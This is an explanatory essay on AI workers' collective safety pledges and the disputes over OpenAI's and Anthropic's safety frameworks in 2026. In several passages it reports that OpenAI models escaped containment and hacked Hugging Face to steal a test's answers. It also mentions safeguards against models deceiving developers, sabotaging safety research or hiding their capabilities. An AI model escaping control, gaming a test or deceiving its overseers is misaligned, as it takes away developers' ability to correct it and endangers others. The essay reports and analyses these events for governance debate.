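# Collective pledges by technology workers to act together on AI safety red lines

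## What is a collective safety pledge?

A collective safety pledge is a promise among workers at one or more AI companies to take a stated action together, such as pausing work, if a developer crosses a stated safety limit. Interest in such joint action grew during 2026. In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and some researchers have since formed groups, including the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, to press for safeguards.

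Suppose a company has publicly promised not to release any model that can walk a novice through making a biological weapon until outside testers have tried and failed to get that help from it. The company's own tests then show that a new model has this ability. Outside testing would take two months and a competitor is about to launch, so the company releases the model without it. In response, 200 of the company's researchers, who had signed a pledge the year before, stop all work on making models more capable, but none of them resign.

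### The five parts of a pledge

The case has enough detail to show each of the five things that a pledge has to settle.

1. **Red line**: the limit that the signatories say the company must not cross. In the case it is "no release of a model with this ability before the outside testing". The researchers copied it from the company's own promise, but they could have drawn a stricter line that the company had never accepted.
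2. **Trigger**: the event that obliges the signatories to act. In the case this is the release itself. A pledge could instead name a ruling by an outside panel as its trigger, and then the company might cross the red line in March while the duty to stop work began only in May.
3. **Quota**: the number of signatories needed before the pledge binds anyone. Suppose the researchers had set it at 150. With 140 names the release would have obliged nobody to do anything. With 200 it obliges all of them.
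4. **Action**: what the signatories must do. These researchers refuse capability work and stay in their jobs.
5. **Duration**: how long they must do it. Suppose the pledge ran for 30 days, or until the company completed the outside testing if that came sooner. The company then knows what would end the stoppage.

Real proposals fill in these parts differently, and some leave one out. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the web forum LessWrong in May 2026, has no red line. Researchers would promise to step away from capability work for at least K months (the proposal leaves K open) once enough of their peers across the leading companies had made the same promise. The advantage of using this quota as the trigger is that nobody has to argue about whether a company has broken a rule. But no company can avert the stoppage by keeping a particular promise, so the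 pledge would slow the whole field while giving companies much less reason to behave well than a red line would.

The same proposal lets signatories choose among several actions. They could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to the office and work only on safety projects. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, another LessWrong post, considers a much harsher action, an agreement to resign together if the employer crosses certain red lines. It stresses that many people should sign one identical text, since an employer can take one clear threat into account when making a decision but can do little with hundreds of slightly different ones. However, workers can resign only once, and a commenter under the post observed that people who leave lose whatever bargaining power they had with the company. Workers who stop for 30 days can still withhold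 their labour again afterwards.

Collective action can also be less open. UK staff at Google DeepMind voted to unionise in May 2026, and Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, relays a report that they were considering "research strikes". Staff would avoid work likely to substantially improve core products, such as the company's Gemini models, but keep making minor updates so that managers did not notice. This secrecy protects individuals but fits less well with a pledge, which works partly by telling the employer beforehand how staff will respond to a given decision.

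### How a pledge differs from related acts

People who worry about their employer's conduct have other options, several of which superficially resemble a pledge. Comparing what each option obliges a person to do, and when, helps to tell them apart.

Signing an open letter usually commits the signer to nothing further. In July 2026, more than 1,100 staff at nearly a dozen AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed and that Anthropic endorsed the petition. An employer would find it much harder to join a promise by its own staff to stop work than a request for someone else to act.

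A professional oath binds the person who swears it immediately and for the rest of her career, whatever her colleagues do. If one of the researchers in the imagined case had sworn to put public safety first, the oath might have required her to refuse work on the release even if she was the only one refusing. The pledge would have required nothing of her until 149 others had joined.

Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, a board or the public, whereas signatories of a pledge withhold labour. A worker could have blown the whistle in March, on the day she saw the test results, without waiting for the release or anyone's agreement. A pledge can also depend on whistleblowing. If the company had used the dangerous model only internally, most signatories might never have learned that it was time to act unless a colleague told them.

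An individual can resign without a prior promise, and the resignation places no duty on those who stay. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he had said, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work. The Irish Times found that an employee had written in a staff group chat that Coxon's comments were what "we've all been saying". At least some staff agreed with him, but they had no arrangement for turning that agreement into action. A collective pledge is an attempt to make such an arrangement in advance.

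A collective safety pledge most closely resembles a union, a standing organisation that bargains over pay and conditions. Union members normally decide whether to strike when a dispute comes up, while signatories of a pledge decide beforehand how to respond to one kind of event. Workers could write a pledge inside a union or without one. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog essay of November 2026, argues that AI researchers may not need a formally recognised union, because US labour law gives some protection to any two or more employees who act together over their working conditions. How far that protection covers complaints about AI safety is a difficult legal question.

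### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

The researchers in the imagined case easily chose a red line because their employer had already written one down. Many real AI companies have done something similar in a safety framework, a document that states which model capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The safety threshold is the capability level at which the company must have safeguards in place or halt.

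The basic form is an if-then commitment, as Holden Karnofsky calls it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or development if it needs more time to prepare them. In his main example, the "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A developer that cannot do this should neither release the model nor keep it. Because tests are imprecise, Karnofsky adds, a company can act when a model comes close to the threshold.

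He also points out that people can accept such a commitment while disagreeing about how soon the danger will arrive. Those who expect it soon get safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive will believe they have agreed to little more than some testing. A pledge tied to a framework should work the same way. A researcher who thinks her employer's models are decades from the threshold can sign expecting to give up little.

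This form appeals to workers because it narrows the argument. Management has already said which capabilities would be dangerous, so workers only have to show that X happened and Y did not. It may also suit executives. Astral Codex Ten argues that companies struggle to make credible promises because nobody inside can enforce them, and that an organised staff could help executives be taken seriously.

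The conditions in these if-then commitments are now being met in practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which required stronger safeguards. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described pausing internal training and holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as ways to meet the company's safety standards. This is the company's own account of its conduct.

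The frameworks are hard to build a pledge on, partly because they are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the documents of twelve developers and found many commitments too loose for a reader to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had complied. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would still score only 54%, three times the current median. If outside assessors with ample time cannot tell whether a company has kept a commitment, 200 researchers in the middle of a product launch may well disagree about it.

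The other is that the company owns the document and can change it. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR's *Published company policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, now includes versions up to 3.4, four of them new between February and May 2026. Some revisions are minor, but others matter a good deal. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, summed up the original promise as one to stop building if the models' capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. Anthropic has since loosened that promise. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began to rewrite its framework in August 2026 after Astra neared the critical threshold. If a pledge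 said only "the company must follow its framework", its meaning would change whenever the company edited the framework. Signatories who want a fixed line have to copy the wording into the pledge, or name the version and date they mean.

Many of the frameworks stem from an international promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

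The text describes these commitments as voluntary and says a company's approach "may evolve" if the company publicly explains the change. A signatory could therefore raise one of its own thresholds and argue that it had kept to the agreement. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, noted that the agreement had no legal weight and defined no specific thresholds. An earlier promise also gave some grounds for doubt. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. According to press reports cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, three of them had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024.

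Law has since begun to cover some of these matters. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices match emerging requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European Union code of practice. The company said its Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

### Why workers might have leverage

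AI companies may find it hard to ignore a stoppage by their engineers. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, the labour law professor Kate Andrias writes that engineers who build generative AI are expensive to hire and train, hard to replace, and able to see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can. In the imagined case, the researchers knew in March what the new model could do, while outsiders knew only that a new product had appeared. Astral Codex Ten claims that a company would want to negotiate if even a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, whatever the law said. Both writers want AI workers to organise, so their estimates of this leverage may be a little high. Lovely expects the leverage to fade once AI systems can do AI research themselves and companies can buy chips instead of hiring researchers. A commenter under *Could Frontier AI Researchers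 Collectively Slow the Race?* suggested that progress may already depend more on computing power and data than on people, in which case even a well-supported stoppage would slow it only a little.

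## What have technology workers signed so far?

Since 2016, thousands of technology workers have signed public statements about what their industry should refuse to do. Signers of the 2016 and 2018 statements promised to refuse certain work themselves. Signers of the two large 2026 statements, most of them staff at leading AI companies, asked others to act and made no promise about their own conduct.

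### The Never Again pledge

Donald Trump campaigned for president in 2016 on ideas that included a registry of Muslims and the deportation of millions of immigrants. On 13 December, five weeks after he won, more than 100 employees of Google, Twitter, Salesforce and other technology companies pledged not to help his administration with either (Fortune, 2016). The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, put the number of signatories at roughly 60 on the day of release and nearly 3,000 by the time the pledge closed. *The neveragain.tech pledge*, an organiser's conference-talk notice on the 33C3 Public Wiki, gives a figure of over 2,800.

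The signatories refused to help create databases that would let the US government target people by race, religion or national origin. They also pledged to press their own employers to collect and keep less data that could help with ethnic or religious targeting, to scale back existing datasets, and to destroy the riskiest ones along with their backups. P2P Foundation's *Never Again Campaign* reproduces these commitments. Signatories could start on this work immediately, before anyone ordered a registry. This was a sensible precaution, because a company cannot hand over a dataset it has already destroyed, even if management later overrules its staff.

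The pledge then listed what a worker would do if she discovered that her organisation was misusing data in a way she considered illegal or unethical. She would first try to correct the misuse with colleagues and leaders. If that failed, she would speak out publicly and blow the whistle, taking care not to endanger users. If she had the authority, she would use every available legal defence to stop the practice. If she lacked that authority and the organisation forced her to take part, she would resign.

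An employer could fairly easily avoid triggering the pledge's harshest promise, which was to resign. Suppose an engineer learned that another team at her company was matching customer records to religious affiliation for a government agency. The pledge required her to complain, and to go public if that did not work. It did not clearly require her to resign unless the company made her do the matching herself, and a sensible manager would give that job to someone who had not signed.

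The pledge had a red line, a trigger and a series of escalating actions. It had no quota, so each signatory had the same obligations whether 60 people had signed or 3,000. Each also decided alone whether the company's conduct was unethical. In practice, the pledge was closer to a professional oath than to a collective pledge, because every signatory could keep it without acting together with anyone else.

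The data brokers Acxiom, Recorded Future and CoreLogic also said they would not help build a Muslim registry, according to media reports. It is unclear whether the pledge influenced them. A government needs only a few willing suppliers to build a registry, so refusals by most of an industry may not prevent one. AI workers who stop work at one company face much the same problem if its competitors carry on.

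### The Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge

AI researchers made the next promise, which concerned weapons that select and kill people without a human decision. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, announced it in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. By then, over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries had signed, along with 2,400 individuals from 90 countries. The Independent counted 170 organisations and 2,464 individuals. The signatories included Google DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

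Some signatories of the pledge against lethal autonomous weapons had already asked the United Nations to consider new rules for them. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) notes that they had never before promised individually not to develop such weapons. In the text on the Future of Life Institute's site, the signatories called for strong international norms, regulations and laws against the weapons. Because these did not yet exist, they chose to hold themselves to a high standard in the meantime and pledged to "neither participate in nor support" the weapons' development, manufacture, trade or use.

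This pledge is a personal commitment that applied from the moment of signing. It required little sacrifice from many signatories, who included University College London and many people whose work had little to do with weapons. If a signatory's employer starts making weapons, she must not take part or lend support, but she need not protest, tell anyone or leave. The Never Again pledge required considerably more in that situation.

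The promise has also become harder to apply. In 2018, an engineer could usually tell whether she was working on a weapon, but an engineer who improves a general-purpose model today may not know whether a military customer will later connect it to a weapon. People can also reasonably disagree about whether her work "supports" the result. Although Google DeepMind had signed the promise, more than 100 of Google's AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, in February 2026, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder. They wanted Google to rule out using its Gemini models for surveillance of American citizens or for autonomous weapons without human oversight.

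### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Later statements by AI company staff mostly addressed what their employers should do. In the Right to Warn letter, covered in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to confidentiality agreements. A letter with many more signatories followed in February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic insisted that the military not use its technology to surveil US citizens or run fully autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

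Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported. They wanted their leaders to refuse two uses, domestic mass surveillance and killing people without human oversight. They also claimed that the Pentagon had considered using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. That law lets the US government direct private companies in the name of national defence.

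If a company in Google's position refused the Pentagon and OpenAI accepted the same terms, the company would lose the contract without preventing the use it objected to. A joint refusal would remove that worry, at least among the companies that joined. The letter showed a good understanding of this problem, but it asked executives to make the joint refusal.

The number of signatures rose quickly:

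- The earliest count, in The Decoder, was 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI.
- On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total at more than 200.
- Engadget soon had over 450, almost 400 of them from Google.
- On 28 February there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). This is a small blog, but its figures fit the counts on either side.
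- By 10 March, Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900.
- TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* gives almost a thousand.

About half of the signatories had given their names at the time of Engadget's report. The rest had signed anonymously, but the organisers had confirmed that these signatories were current employees.

None of the signers promised to do anything if their leaders said no. The letter showed executives that several hundred employees objected to the Pentagon's terms, but not whether any of them would refuse to work on the contract, or for how long.

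Engadget reported a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed the same red lines as Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and agreed one with OpenAI. Fortune reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Both men had a commercial interest in the argument, so neither is a neutral witness to whether OpenAI kept to those red lines. If the 93 OpenAI signatories had promised to stop work when the company crossed them, they would have had to decide whether it had. They promised nothing when they signed in February, so they could carry on working in March without breaking their word.

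Some employees of rival companies went further and filed an amicus brief, a submission to a court by people who are not parties to the case, in support of Anthropic's legal fight. They said they signed in a personal capacity. Filing a brief for a competitor takes some courage, but it does not involve withholding labour from an employer.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier", a petition from AI company staff published on 28 July 2026, drew more signatures than the Pentagon letter and asked for less. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures two days later. When the list stood at 1,134, it included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

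Many of the signatories were senior. Fortune (2026) named Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and had also signed the weapons pledge in 2018. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 stayed anonymous. That share, a little under a quarter, is much smaller than in the Pentagon letter but still surprisingly high for a petition that some of the signatories' own bosses had signed. Organisers can count anonymous supporters, but colleagues could not check whether those people had kept a promise to stop work.

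The petition's signatories wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that society might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder pointed out that the petition calls only for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a stop or a pause.

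The signatories of the weapons pledge also thought that the world lacked the means to manage an arms race, and they bound themselves until governments acted. The signatories of 2026 asked a government to build the missing tools and left their own work as it was. This choice is defensible, because a researcher can avoid making weapons and still have a career in AI, whereas many of these people would have to give up their jobs if they promised not to advance AI capabilities. One company's restraint might also achieve little if its rivals kept going. However, these reasons are weaker for a promise that binds only once people at several companies have made it, an option the petition left out.

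OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition as companies, according to thezvi. Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported. Their support probably helped bring in senior people and may have given the petition more weight in Washington. It also makes the signature count weak evidence of how many staff would defy their employer, because signing did not require anyone to.

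In September the companies made promises of their own. The Irish Times reported that Altman told OpenAI staff the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, and Hassabis supported the call. On the same day, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

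The petition may have contributed to this, but other events could explain it just as well. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic four days before Amodei's essay. The companies also had reasons to prefer government action to a private deal. They feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause, according to two people cited in a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times.

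By October, three former OpenAI employees were worried that the company might go back on its promise about outside evaluators, while OpenAI said it remained committed. In November, Astral Codex Ten suggested that organised staff could demand independent evaluators with employee-level access by a fixed date. A date would help a good deal, because staff can hardly call a promise broken if the company can always say it is still working on it.

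Anthropic's lobbying also seems at odds with its public endorsement of tools for slowing AI development. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately circulating. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved the whole case again. On Wiblin's account, the government would find this power very hard to use. He wants more outside pressure on AI companies, and he was reading a leaked draft that may have changed since.

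### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff on social media on 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's resignation. According to The Irish Times, the group began as a small side project. It aims to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments".

Mishkin addressed people wondering whether to leave as Coxon had. She encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". A collective pledge is a fairly direct answer to that question. The stated aim starts from commitments companies have already made, so members would not have to agree on a new red line before acting.

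Much less is known about what the Coalition has done. In November, Astral Codex Ten wrote that the Coalition was "already helping support interested employees" and was looking into ways to do more. The essay did not name a publication, a list of members or a campaign. Six searches on 4 December 2026 found no website for the group. It may well be doing most of its work privately, since its members' jobs could be at risk, but so far it has not publicly asked workers to sign a pledge.

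### Is any binding pledge in force?

A news search in early December 2026 found no public pledge at a leading AI company that obliges its signatories to act if the company crosses a red line. The search may have missed one, or staff might have made a private agreement that the press has not reported.

The nearest thing to a collective pledge is still the proposal *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*. It argues for a conditional pledge because a public willingness to take costly action is a stronger signal than a stated belief that research should slow down, even before anyone has to stop work. The record since February gives some support to that view. In September, AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. An executive who has received several such letters, and endorsed one, has little reason to expect the next one to interrupt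 anyone's work.

| Text | Signatures | What signatories demanded | What they promised to do themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never Again pledge (December 2016) | Roughly 60 on the day of release; nearly 3,000 at closing | Less collection and retention of data that could help target people by ethnicity or religion | Refuse to build the databases; raise misuse internally, then publicly; resign if forced to take part |
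| Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge (July 2018) | 2,400 individuals and over 160 organisations at launch | International norms, regulations and laws against the weapons | Neither take part in nor support developing, making, trading or using them |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" (February 2026) | More than 200 on 27 February; nearly 900 by 10 March | That Google and OpenAI refuse two military uses of their models | Nothing |
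| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | More than 1,200 by 30 July | US support for international tools to pace automated AI development | Nothing |

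## What would count as a breach, and who would decide?

Twice in 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether the company had followed its own safety framework, and both disputes were about the meaning of a few words. Workers who had pledged to stop work over a breach would have had to settle those disputes themselves, probably within days.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against such a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI also broke SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow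 it.

OpenAI responded that it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law with*). It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on the point but said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

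Even if everyone had agreed on the wording, it would have been hard to apply, because the alleged breach depended on two capabilities that OpenAI could not measure with confidence. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own staff. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists long-range autonomy among the capabilities that the company was still learning to evaluate. OpenAI also gave the model its High rating without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold, according to the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*.

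Better tests would only partly solve this. In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky writes that the ideal test of whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon would be to have novices try. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a competent adviser, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. It is therefore easier to show that a model is below a threshold than above it. A pledge could allow for this by triggering action once the company can no longer rule the capability out.

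The California attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating the Midas Project's claim. California sued OpenAI in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but the attorney general's quoted remarks were about the Hugging Face hack and other losses of control. A court may eventually decide whether OpenAI broke the law, but workers who have pledged to act together cannot wait nine months for a lawsuit to begin.

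### When did OpenAI reach "Critical"?

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had said that at this level it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

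The models that hacked Hugging Face in July found an unknown flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke in to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts thought this might be enough. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models had reached the Critical level. He also saw how OpenAI could disagree, because "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the ones the models used. That objection applies only to the first definition. Under the second, the dispute would be about whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was new.

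The company took more than a month to announce a Critical model, and when it did, the model was a different one:

- **25 July**: Fortune published the experts' views. OpenAI did not answer its questions about the threshold and promised a technical report once it had finished a review.
- **7 August**: In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical. It said Astra had played no part in the hack. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had, as High. It gave no separate rating for the other, a prototype that it had already deactivated.
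- **18 August**: The company reported a two-week pause in some training, and said its largest planned run was still on hold, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also said that it would change the framework.
- **28 August**: OpenAI restarted a large training run it had paused, having put new safety and security requirements in place.
- **1 September**: OpenAI named Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

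Suppose that some OpenAI staff had pledged to stop work if the company kept developing any Critical model without the required safeguards. If they had accepted the experts' reading, they would have had to stop on 25 July. Waiting for OpenAI's own declaration would have taken another 38 days, and they would then have had no reason to stop, because the company announced the Critical rating and the safeguards together. A company that decides both whether a model is Critical and whether it has the required safeguards can always keep such a pledge from taking effect, even unintentionally.

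Some of the record supports OpenAI. On 7 August, more than three weeks before it designated Astra as Critical, it paused any Astra work that fell short of its stricter controls. Its public evidence about Astra was also stronger than that about the July models. In expert tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system, which is close to the kind of flaw Johnston thought the threshold might require. OpenAI may have applied its definition fairly consistently, but its staff would still have struggled to check this in July, when the company would not state its view.

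### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Anthropic's case is simpler because the company changed the text openly. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause development and deployment if its models reached the next capability level before adequate safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it has moved many of the most demanding safeguards into the second group.

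Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason as a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report another reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. A pledge would add to that incentive, since the company would then also lose its researchers if it made the declaration.

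Anthropic still says that it will delay in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then hold back until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed that it had a significant lead. Staff would struggle to use this commitment as the trigger for a pledge, because they would need to know what rival companies had not yet released and what their own executives believed about the company's lead.

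The revision also removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding it hard to show its models had not reached. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one year. A pledge tied to the lower threshold would have lost its trigger just as the question of whether a model had reached it became urgent. A more innocent explanation for the change is that Anthropic had already chosen to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models so that it did not have to rely on such close judgements, and the new policy requires regular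 risk reports.

People who follow Anthropic disagree about how bad the change was. Many outsiders consider it a broken commitment, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund also disliked it at first but changed their minds. They point out that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, and they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They would rather Anthropic be honest than maintain a promise it would not follow. This is fair to Anthropic, but staff lose a commitment they could have held the company to. A pledge could help to enforce promises that management might otherwise break under pressure.

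### Whose wording should a pledge use?

A trigger copied from the company's framework is easier to defend because management has already approved it. But the company can change the threshold, as Anthropic did in February, and it also interprets the text. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes those judgement calls.

Signatories who write their own red line avoid both problems, but management can reply that it never agreed to that line. Their text will also become outdated. In 2024, Anthropic decided that the threshold it had set a year earlier for models that could copy themselves and survive unaided was too low to require its next level of safeguards. Signatories who had written that threshold into a pledge might have had to stop work over a capability they no longer considered dangerous.

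A pledge also has to exclude trivial breaches. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. Under a pledge to act on "any breach of the framework", its researchers would have had to stop work because of that delay.

A workable compromise is to take the definition of the dangerous capability from a dated copy of the company's framework and add a simple test of the company's conduct. It is hard to judge whether a model is "Critical", but most employees could check on release day whether an outside tester had already published a report. The company could still hire an undemanding tester, so the pledge would need to list acceptable ones.

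### Three possible deciders

Someone still has to decide whether the line has been crossed. The obvious candidates are the company, an outside panel and the signatories themselves.

| Decider | Access to evidence | Delay | False alarms | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own declaration | Full | As long as the company likes | Few | None |
| An outside panel | Whatever the company grants | Weeks or months | Depends on access and skill | Good, if the company neither pays nor chooses the panel |
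| A vote of signatories | Uneven, since only some staff see the tests | Days | Probably many after a public scandal | Free of management, but the voters' own jobs are at stake |

A company will rarely declare a breach that hasn't happened, because a declaration is expensive. OpenAI's precautionary High rating in February suggests that a company will sometimes declare early, at least when it can still release the model. The main worry is missed breaches, since the people who decide are also responsible for the product. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and then tell the board.

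The best recent evidence on how an outside panel might work is the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit worked at OpenAI for two days, and then returned twice, for six days in total. Because there was so much material, they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team still published its findings quickly for an investigation of this size, in August, the month after the hack. But it was mainly asking what had happened, and a pledge's panel would also have to decide whether what happened broke a rule.

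Signatories may know a lot before any panel arrives. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with staff who have regular clearance, so hundreds of potential voters could read what outsiders cannot. Staff who learn more from their own projects may not be free to show colleagues the evidence, and many will be nervous about trying. In October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If voters cannot discuss the evidence, their votes will mostly reflect how much they already trust management.

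A panel seems the best of the three for finding breaches, provided it can get access. A company's declaration should also count, since a company has little reason to exaggerate the danger of its own model. I would not rely on a vote to establish the facts, though signatories could use one to decide which complaints the panel should investigate.

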